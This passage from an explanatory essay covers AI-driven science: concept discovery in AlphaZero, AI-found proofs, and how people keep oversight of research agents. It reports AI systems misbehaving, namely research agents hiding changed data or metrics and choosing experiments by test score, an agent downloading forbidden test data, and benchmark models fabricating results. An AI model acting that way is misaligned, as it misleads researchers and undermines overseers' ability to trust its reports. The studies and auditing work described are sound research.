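The second was data leakage, in which a program learns from the cases meant to test it. To detect this, the researchers gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test cases. With 20% wrong labels, even a program that has learned the rule perfectly should score about 80%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had learned from the test labels. Neither system used test data for training. But both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up their own, without saying so in the paper.

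The third was misuse of metrics, the measures used to score a program. The systems chose metrics arbitrarily rather than deliberately reporting only the flattering ones. Their choice could depend on the order in which the instructions listed the metrics, and they sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for.

The fourth fault, selection after the fact, was the most serious. Both systems used test scores to decide which experiments to report, favouring those that did well on the test even if they had done badly in training. Suppose 20 versions of a program are each correct 70% of the time in the long run, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test of 100 cases, the best of them will typically score about 78% by luck. A paper that reports only this version will overstate how well it works, although the score is genuine.

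Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model, acting as an auditor, could detect the faults. With only the finished paper, it judged correctly 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the code and the logs of the whole process, it was right 74% of the time. The experiment shows that the logs and code contain useful evidence, but not how well people would find it. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code from anyone who submits AI-generated research.

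## Can people come to understand what the machine found?

A check can show that a result is true without showing why. The baker could explain her nephew's pattern at once because she already knew about yeast. When an AI system is better at a subject than every expert, there may be nobody who knows enough to explain its findings, and the experts have to learn something new from the system. The clearest test of whether they can is in chess, which people have studied for centuries and which programs now play far better than any person.

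### Ideas that only AlphaZero uses

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach some of AlphaZero's ideas to four of the world's best players.

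People and AlphaZero share many ideas about chess, such as the value of a safe king. In most research on interpreting neural networks, researchers look for such shared ideas by starting with a concept they know and searching the network for it. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

To test whether AlphaZero's games contain ideas that human games lack, researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network. They calculated how many independent directions it took to describe the network's activity. In one late layer, it took 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The positions themselves took almost the same number (728 and 730), so the gap arose inside the network. This hints that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but both layer counts describe AlphaZero's network rather than what human players know.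 A player may know an idea that rarely appears in the sampled games.

### How to find a concept vector

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that stands for one idea the network uses. In the layer the researchers mainly studied, every chess position produces 16,384 numbers. The vector gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the idea is present. The method can therefore miss ideas that the network stores in a more complicated way.

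The researchers looked for positions where AlphaZero's most advanced knowledge mattered, so they chose ones in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. For each position, the tree search supplies the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several inferior lines. If an idea explains the preference, the preferred line should score higher on it at every step. The task is then to

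minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every step *t* and every inferior line *j*.

Here **v** is the concept vector, **z**⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line, and **z**⁻ is its activity along an inferior one. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in **v**. Keeping this sum small makes most weights exactly zero, which removes irrelevant parts of the network's activity. A vector of all zeros would also satisfy these inequalities, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some minimum gap.

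Suppose a layer has only three units and the minimum gap is 1.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score with weights (0, 0, −⅓) | Score with weights (0, ½, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line | 3 | 6 | 1 | −0.33 | 3 |
| Inferior line A | 3 | 4 | 4 | −1.33 | 2 |
| Inferior line B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the program compares the preferred line only with A, the smallest solution is a weight of −⅓ on unit 3. But this solution ranks B above the preferred line. If the program also compares the preferred line with B, the smallest solution is a weight of ½ on unit 2. Each additional inferior line can rule out an accidental explanation.

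Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people already have names for. On held-out examples, the vectors for individual chess pieces satisfied 99% of the comparisons, and those for strategic themes 92%. Strengthening a theme's vector inside the network made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so the network seems to use these vectors when it chooses a move.

The researchers tested whether the concepts represented by the new vectors could be taught, and eliminated 97.6% of them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less.

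A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of main directions in human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

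### Four grandmasters

The players, all current or former world champions, first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They learned only from these examples, as chess students often do, and nobody gave them a name or rule for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each phase | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
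|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

The study gives totals of 36 or 48 puzzles per player, but these totals include the second viewing, so each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 answers. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

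In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves it further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the apparently wasted time lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still be better off. Players have long used bishops to provoke such weaknesses, but doing so to prepare this kind of queen sacrifice may be new. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever", and the grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two.

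Another concept was valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one, preferring to deal with the material first. Schut and colleagues suggest that rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, make people overlook plans that AlphaZero considers.

The players may have improved for other reasons. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, they could have started looking for strange moves without learning any particular concept. The last set of puzzles may also have been easier. A control group of players who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions would have helped rule out these explanations. The researchers made that comparison for the student network but not for people.

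An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so players got no credit for finding an equally good alternative. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), calls the human study preliminary and small, and presents it as a proof of concept. The study is reasonable evidence that experts can learn to anticipate some of AlphaZero's unusual plans from a few examples, but it is less certain whether they learned the idea in the concept vector.

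### Concepts in models of proteins, fluids and disease

Researchers have begun to look for concepts in scientific models too. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) studied a language model trained on protein sequences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a single layer, they found more than 2,000 features that matched concepts biologists already use, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules. Other features seemed coherent but matched nothing in the databases. These might reflect new biology, gaps in the databases, or quirks of the model.

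In *Physics Steering*, Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts how fluids and other physical systems change over time. They compared the model's activity on two kinds of flow and used the difference as a concept vector. Adding the vector to the model's activity during a new prediction could make a physical feature appear, and subtracting it could remove the feature. This is good evidence that the model uses the concept, but physicists already knew about these features.

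In January 2026, the AI company Goodfire examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood and reported that the model relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. People can state this finding in a sentence and test it without the model.

Chess made the experiment with the grandmasters much easier. AlphaZero's record shows that its ideas work, and a player can try one out in a few minutes. A protein feature that matches nothing in the databases has no such record, so biologists may need months of laboratory work to find out whether it means anything.

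### From an AI proof to three pages

Mathematicians have had a lot of practice learning from AI since OpenAI's release in October 2026. One paper in the release proves that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would be zeros of *L*-functions, which number theorists use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The generalised Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from some trivial exceptions, an *L*-function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is ½. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number very close to 1 and mean that primes behave very strangely.

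Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians soon posted one simpler proof after another. Ben Green of the University of Oxford got an especially elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Others used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to simplify Green's version. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, tried to use more elementary tools, which shortened the proof to three pages. The tools probably matter more for understanding than the length does, because a short proof can still depend on difficult theorems that it cites.

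Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another of the new proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. Kerr asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details alone, and goes back with questions when stuck. This is like asking a colleague about their paper, and trying to fill in the details also shows Kerr whether the explanation was good enough.

In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Terence Tao proposed a better way to compare the new proofs than counting pages. It uses an old problem about factorisation. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If you allow √−5, for example, then

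6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

Number systems built from √−*d* have unique factorisation when *d* is 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 or 163. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that this list is complete. A large tenth value of *d* would produce a Landau–Siegel zero roughly 1/√*d* away from 1. A proof that uses explicit numbers to rule out such zeros therefore limits how large a tenth value could be. Dorian Goldfeld's 1976 argument gave a limit of *e*⁷⁰⁰⁰, which Joseph Oesterlé later reduced to *e*⁵⁵.

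Tao asked people to use AI to calculate the limit that each new proof gives, without relying on Heegner's result. The calculations are tedious for a person, but comparing the limits could show which way of arranging the argument is strongest. If one of the limits is low enough for a computer to check the remaining cases, that would also give a new proof that the list is complete.

People who rewrite an AI proof may also improve the theorem. In the 3SUM problem, a program must determine whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. Standard methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, it must find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Standard methods take about *n*³ steps for a network of *n* points. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used these assumptions to argue that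 many other problems are hard.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces *n*² by less than 2%, so the result won't make software noticeably faster. A readable proof is especially important because the result's value lies in what people can learn from it about these problems.

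### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians are at a much earlier stage with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the distribution of prime numbers never strays too far from the expected pattern, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a large family of *L*-functions.

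The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. The organisations behind Lean confirmed the proof the next day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge's figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

Many mathematicians were both thrilled and frustrated. The number theorist Frank Calegari began *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) with the word "Amazing!", then repeated a message for students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not proving things first. Calegari looks forward to learning how the proof works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas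 will take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Tao calls this work digestion. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three AI-assisted proofs by how well they have been digested. All three are by Alpöge, alone or with colleagues. People can read the proof of the result on the Euler equations for fluids. The paper on the Navier–Stokes equations has a clear general strategy, but someone still needs to write it up properly. For the Riemann proof, there was only the Lean code.

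Efforts to make the proof easier to understand began quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and a more readable one of about 300,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the shorter version and describes it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the original proof for the simplest case. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements but proves none of them outright. It is a draft and clearly marks what a reader still has to take from the Lean code.

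Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Arithmetic gives an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers.
2. Analysis shows that if there were a zero with a real part greater than ½, it would eventually push the sums above this limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros have a mirror symmetry around the line where the real part is ½. If there are none on the right of the line, there are none on the left, so they all lie on it.

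Number theorists understand the second and third steps well. The first is harder because it combines tools from several advanced areas. People can therefore outline the proof and explain why it leads to the hypothesis, but they can't yet say in simple terms why the limit on the sums holds.

### Does an unreadable proof solve the problem?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think a proof can be valid without giving people understanding. In *After Math* (2026), written after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September, they distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid chain of steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. People used to need the ideas before they could construct a very complicated logical proof, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce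 a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede call the result an answer, and reserve "solution" for a proof that is both valid and intelligible.

They add that an inspiring argument with gaps can also hold a field back. Soon afterwards, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the proof failed because the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

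De Toffoli and Duede also argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians who read a proof don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because in principle they can check every step. Nobody can check 17 million lines, so people have to trust the computers that did. This is a real difference, although mathematicians also trusted their colleagues about the 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups, which few could have checked alone.

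But "empty" seems too strong. As Yates notes, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these no longer need the condition. An AI can apparently also build on a proof before people understand it. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended the method to *L*-functions for other number systems, though its results still depend on three published theorems.

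People lack the ideas. Tao warned about this in a series of posts in September 2026, before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, so a yes-or-no answer would change little for them. The Navier–Stokes problem was valuable mainly because solving it should teach mathematicians something. An AI solution that teaches them little could, in Tao's words, contaminate "the problem as a source of further advances", since people have less reason to work on a question with a known answer. The Landau–Siegel proofs are encouraging because knowing the answer seems to have attracted people to that problem.

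Someone still has to explain what the machine found. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did, including which steps are new, and that OpenAI had not done this for its papers. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite the papers and complete their citations in *oai-math-revised* (2026). Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as they have for new proofs. Tao's lecture *Math 2.0* (2026) describes a future in which AI tools support this kind of work. According to McBurnett, Tao finds AI's record as a writer "decidedly mixed" so far, because it spends too long on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones.

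### What counts as understanding?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a widely used definition of opacity in 2009, when writing about computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that matters for trusting or explaining its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this because of the kind of creature they are. By this definition, the Riemann proof is opaque to everyone today. It may or may not be essentially opaque, but the speed at which people and AI have shortened it suggests that at least some of the opacity will disappear.

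Transparency would not be enough for understanding, since a person might read every line of a program and still not see what it does. Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) offers a more practical criterion. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Putting numbers into the gas law doesn't require the same understanding.

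The grandmasters partly passed a test of this kind. Without a stated rule, they recognised what AlphaZero would do in new positions. One of them also explained what the pawn's advance would do to Black's position, which is some evidence that they had learned the reason for the pattern and not only how to recognise it.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) applied de Regt's criterion to machines in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. An AI can help people understand something by showing them what they could not otherwise see, or by inspiring new ideas. For the AI itself to count as understanding a theory, it would have to recognise the theory's consequences without exact calculation and pass this ability on to a person. They propose a test in which a teacher, either human or AI, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both. If the referee cannot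 tell the AI's explanations from a human teacher's by their quality, the AI counts as understanding the theory.

This test would also help judge whether people understand what they have learned from an AI. For example, a student who understood the Riemann proof could say which step would fail if one of its ingredients were slightly weaker, while someone who had only memorised a summary probably couldn't.

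Duede (2023) argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity often does little harm, because scientists can use an opaque model to find an idea and then justify the idea in some other way. For example, nobody needed to know how the network predicted a knot's signature, because the theorem about the slope has its own proof. Opacity matters much more when the model's output is the evidence, as when scientists accept a prediction in place of a measurement. The argument is convincing, but it is about whether people are justified in believing a result. The Riemann proof justifies its theorem as well as any proof can, and people still want to know why the theorem is true.

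*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three ways in which scientists who use AI may think they understand when they do not. Because an AI can explain a subject, they may believe they understand it more deeply than they do. They may believe they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test. And they may believe that an AI has no point of view, although its data and its builders give it one.

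The paper makes an argument and doesn't test scientists who use AI, so it can't show how common these illusions are. But the first resembles one that psychologists have measured. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and locks, lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. A fluent explanation from an AI could easily produce the same overconfidence, and trying to explain the subject without help is a simple way to check for it. Filling in the details of a proof alone, as Kerr does, is one such check.

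### Are some relationships too long to explain?

Some short theorems have only extremely long formal proofs, and no formula can take the length of a theorem and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If such a formula existed, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement in arithmetic.

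A statement can have a short explanation even when its formal proof is long. One example is "this statement has no proof shorter than a million pages", in a formal system that never proves anything false. If the statement had a shorter proof, it would be false, but the system can't prove false statements. So it has no shorter proof, which means it is true. The system can also prove it by checking every shorter candidate, but that proof takes at least a million pages. The explanation takes only a few sentences because it relies on reasoning about the system from outside.

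A long first proof is poor evidence that a theorem has no simple explanation. OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros led to a three-page proof within weeks. The Riemann proof may shrink in the same way, as Alpöge expects. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as saying that a real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment", meaning that mathematicians lack the right concepts. If many people and strong AI systems tried for years to shorten the proof and it stayed thousands of pages long, that would be some evidence that the difficulty is real, but a new concept could still make a simpler proof possible.

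Researchers can compare a model that predicts well with the best formula they can find at each length. If the formulas' accuracy on held-out data rises quickly and then levels off near the model's, the relationship can be stated briefly. This happened with the one-sentence theory of how people choose between products. If accuracy keeps rising slightly with every added term, the relationship is probably long, at least in terms of the variables people have tried. The right variable can make it much shorter, as the slope did for knots.

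The relationship between DNA and human height probably needs a long description. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) found 12,111 places in the genome where common differences are linked to height. Together these account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Biologists can explain in a sentence that a great many differences each have a tiny effect, but they still need the full list to predict one person's height from their DNA.

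## How can people stay in charge of the process?

People can decide what a study of human height should look for, whose DNA it may use and when to publish the results without knowing what each of the thousands of genetic differences that affect height does. Human oversight means people can see what an AI system does in the research, judge it, correct it and stop it. It depends on which decisions people keep, and on whether they still have the time and knowledge to make them well.

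### The decisions people can keep

Choosing the research question is probably the easiest decision for people to keep, because it takes little time compared with the work that follows. Scientists already share this decision with AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring a subject often asked the AI what to investigate. Those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or assess it.

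If the AI alone chooses what to investigate, nobody may have considered whether the answer matters, and the idea may not be new. *DISCERN* (2026) tested eight language-model agents and gave 46.8% of their 94 hypotheses no credit for novelty. A person's choices can also improve the results. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a scientist choose, edit or replace the hypothesis before each round of research, which agents then carry out. They tested it on predicting how mutations change proteins, using a score that would be 1 if the predicted and measured effects were in exactly the same order. The system scored 0.551 with a scientist steering it and 0.531 when it chose its own hypotheses. The gain is small, and the test involved only one scientist.

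Decisions about data are easy to hand over to an agent because they seem routine. In one international survey, 999,996 in the household income column means that the person gave no answer. An agent that read it as an income would wrongly count those households as very rich. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat a published analysis of this survey. The original paper did not explain how it handled that number or three similar details, so the agents had to guess. Their guesses changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000.

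Someone who knows the survey might spot such a problem at once, but checking every column is slow. Fixed programs can do some of the checking. Zhu and colleagues, whose agents carried out whole social science studies, tested human approval and fixed data programs separately. The failure rate was 20% with both, 35% without human approval, 45% without the fixed programs and 70% without either. Each setup had only 20 runs, so the gap between 35% and 45% is two runs.

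Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. An astronomer used DiscoveryAgent to pick out nearby galaxies from images and brightness measurements. The best model could find 95% of the nearby galaxies, and 88.4% of the galaxies it selected were nearby. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. If a telescope has to observe every galaxy on the list, astronomers may prefer a shorter list with fewer mistakes. An AI that sets its own target cannot take this into account unless someone explains it. People who make this decision themselves have to turn their purpose into a score that an AI cannot raise without serving that purpose, which Tao and colleagues found hard with AlphaEvolve.

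Control over an AI's access to tools and laboratories matters most when a mistake is permanent. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories or in the field. One, a neuroscientist who implants sensors in the brains of rodents, considered the surgery too important to risk an AI's errors. To keep people in control of access, someone has to set limits for each file, account and instrument, and equipment may stand idle while an agent waits for permission.

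Interpretation can go wrong even when the calculations are right. Alizadeh and colleagues asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. When the researchers told the agents to look for findings in favour of the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. But the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mainly because it left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. A researcher can prevent this by writing the rule down beforehand and applying it personally, but that requires reading the estimates instead of the agent's summary.

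The last decision is whether to publish. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an AI cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. The scientists who use it must therefore oversee it, disclose what it did and answer questions about the work.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, the agents tried to measure how a health insurance scheme in rural China affected inflammation, using city residents for comparison. This method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme, but their trends were already diverging before it began. The AI reviewers at first treated this as fixable, but the person in charge refused to publish. Zhu and colleagues counted such refusals as successes. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad results out of journals, but it means the low failure rate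 does not show how many good papers the process produced.

### Before, during and after a step

People can approve a step before the AI takes it, monitor the AI while it works, or audit the work afterwards.

Of these, only approval can prevent a mistake altogether. In Zhu and colleagues' system, a person had to approve the question and the method before seeing any results, so they could not choose whichever method gave the most pleasing answer. But approvals interrupt the work, and people give them when they know least about how the step will turn out.

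Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for dividing a person's attention between approving one particular step and supervising the project in general. The best share to spend on approval is

share = (1/*a*) ln(*cna*/*s*).

Here *n* is the number of candidate answers the AI produces at that step, and *c* measures how similar they are in quality. *a* and *s* measure how useful the person's attention is in approval and in general supervision, respectively. If *a* = 4, *s* = 2 and *c* = 1, the share is 58% for 5 candidates and 75% for 10. If *cna* is no larger than *s*, the share is zero, and the AI should go ahead without approval. The experiment did not measure how long people spent on approvals, so nobody has tested the formula.

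Monitoring can catch unexpected problems, provided someone is watching and can keep up. Few systems make this easy. Of the 19 representative research systems that Emami and colleagues list, seven take feedback mostly on the finished product, and only four let people step in at any moment. Agents could instead ask for help when they need it, but current agents are poor at recognising when they do.

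An audit needs good records. DiscoveryAgent saves every action, and scientists can question an "audit agent" that searches the records for them. To test this, Queen and colleagues planted errors in an AI-written paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the records and an audit agent. Of the 21 problems that the first group reported, 1 matched a planted error. In the second group, 14 of 33 did. The groups were tiny, and the system's developers ran the test, but the difference is large. A newer version of Luo and colleagues' audit experiment had a similar result. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), audits were right 53.7% of the time with only the paper and 81.5% with records of the whole process.

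In the same test, a participant's audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the data reserved for the final test, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers restored the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds.

Some research steps, such as using up a tissue sample, cannot be undone. Approval beforehand therefore suits steps that are dangerous or irreversible, and audits afterwards suit steps that use few resources and can be reversed. For example, a laboratory might require a signature before an AI agent uses a robot arm, but let the agent rewrite its analysis code freely and have people check it later.

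### What 17 scientists told Ai2

In November 2026 Ai2, the research institute that built AutoDiscovery, published interviews with 17 American scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* identifies five dimensions of trust in the interviews: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The scientists want to be able to check the work, protect confidential data, recognise bias, know who is responsible for the result, and see what the agent did.

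Many of the scientists would gladly delegate time-consuming tasks such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and handling administration. They disagreed about other tasks. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* reports that one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if reviewers used it on other people's unpublished work.

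They also worried about expertise. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach one day. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing. The effect probably depends on who delegates the task. An experienced scientist who automates a familiar procedure saves time, but a trainee may miss out on practice.

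Seventeen interviews are enough to discover most common concerns. If 20% of scientists share a worry and each person interviewed mentions the worries they have, the chance that at least one of the 17 mentions it is 1 − 0.8¹⁷, or about 98%. If 5% share the worry, the chance falls to 58%. The interviews cannot show how common a view is. Even with a random sample, if 9 of the 17 held an opinion, the true share among all scientists could plausibly be from 28% to 77%. This sample was not random, because Ai2 drew it from a network of researchers who had taken part in its earlier surveys. Ai2 calls the study exploratory.

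### When a human in the loop is not enough

A process has a "human in the loop" if a person takes part in it, but that person may approve whatever the system produces. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its strength varies with the task, the system's design and who is accountable. People's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a scientist who starts with ten easy successes may check the eleventh answer less carefully.

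Direct evidence from research is more limited. In Liao and colleagues' study, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task needed more expertise. That seems sensible, but it doesn't show how much of the output they accepted without checking, because they may have checked the rest elsewhere.

Designers can make people think harder, for example by asking them for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which such methods reduced over-reliance, but users rated them less favourably than designs that took less effort. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction may therefore choose one that is worse for oversight.

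There may also be too much for people to read. In February 2026 FARS, an automated research system, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. If a reviewer needs four hours per paper, reviewing them all takes 400 hours. The developers recruited human experts anyway. *FARS* (2026) explains that automated reviewers are not designed to detect problems such as nonexistent citations and unverifiable results. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which analyses the same papers, found that most received middling scores from an automated reviewer. Reviewers therefore have few obvious failures to reject, and must decide which of many acceptable-looking papers to spend time on.

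Careful reading has limits too. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. Emami and colleagues cite a recent case in which a check found 100 made-up citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS, an AI research conference, had already accepted.

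Adding AI reviewers helps less than one might expect, because similar models make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an experiment in which a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent votes. If each reviewer independently finds 30% of the errors, nine reviewers together find 96% of them, but two find only 51%.

Finally, people may lose the skill they need to judge the work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* quotes Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, who expects scientists to "start our workday by reviewing the experiments and analyses our agents ran overnight". Latysheva can do this because she knows how to run such analyses herself. Someone who has only reviewed them may not know where they usually go wrong. In a study that Emami and colleagues cite, people who depended on AI coding assistants understood the underlying concepts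 less well. Nobody seems to have followed scientists long enough to measure the effect on their research, but if there is one, it would weaken approval, monitoring and audit.

### How the AI has to behave

People cannot correct a failure that the AI hides from them, so oversight also depends on the AI reporting failed attempts, stating how uncertain it is, disagreeing with an expert who is wrong, and staying within its permissions.

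Developers' published rules include much of this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells its models not to flatter users, to express uncertainty, and to give the same facts however someone phrases an objective question. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for honest answers with well-judged confidence and for work that stays within what people have authorised. It also says it is much better for Claude to report that it cannot do a task than to get around a safeguard.

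In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested whether models admit failure. They wrote 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly and gave them to seven models, for 231 runs in all. Annotators found clear misconduct in 15.6% of the runs and some problem in 34.2%. In one task, the data file contained only column headings. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, described the temperature and vibration of machines that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. Yet this model had the best overall record, with one case of clear misconduct in 33 tasks, compared with 12 for the worst model.

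When data were missing, all seven models made some up, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish from the instructions cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models still made up data just as often. The tasks were designed to elicit this behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary research.

In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) studied how the wording of a request affects a model's report. They paired summaries of four sets of results with four different instructions and gave a model each combination 30 times. A second model judged whether each report drew a wrong conclusion. These are the percentages of reports that did.

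| Results | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for harsh criticism | Request to find something significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
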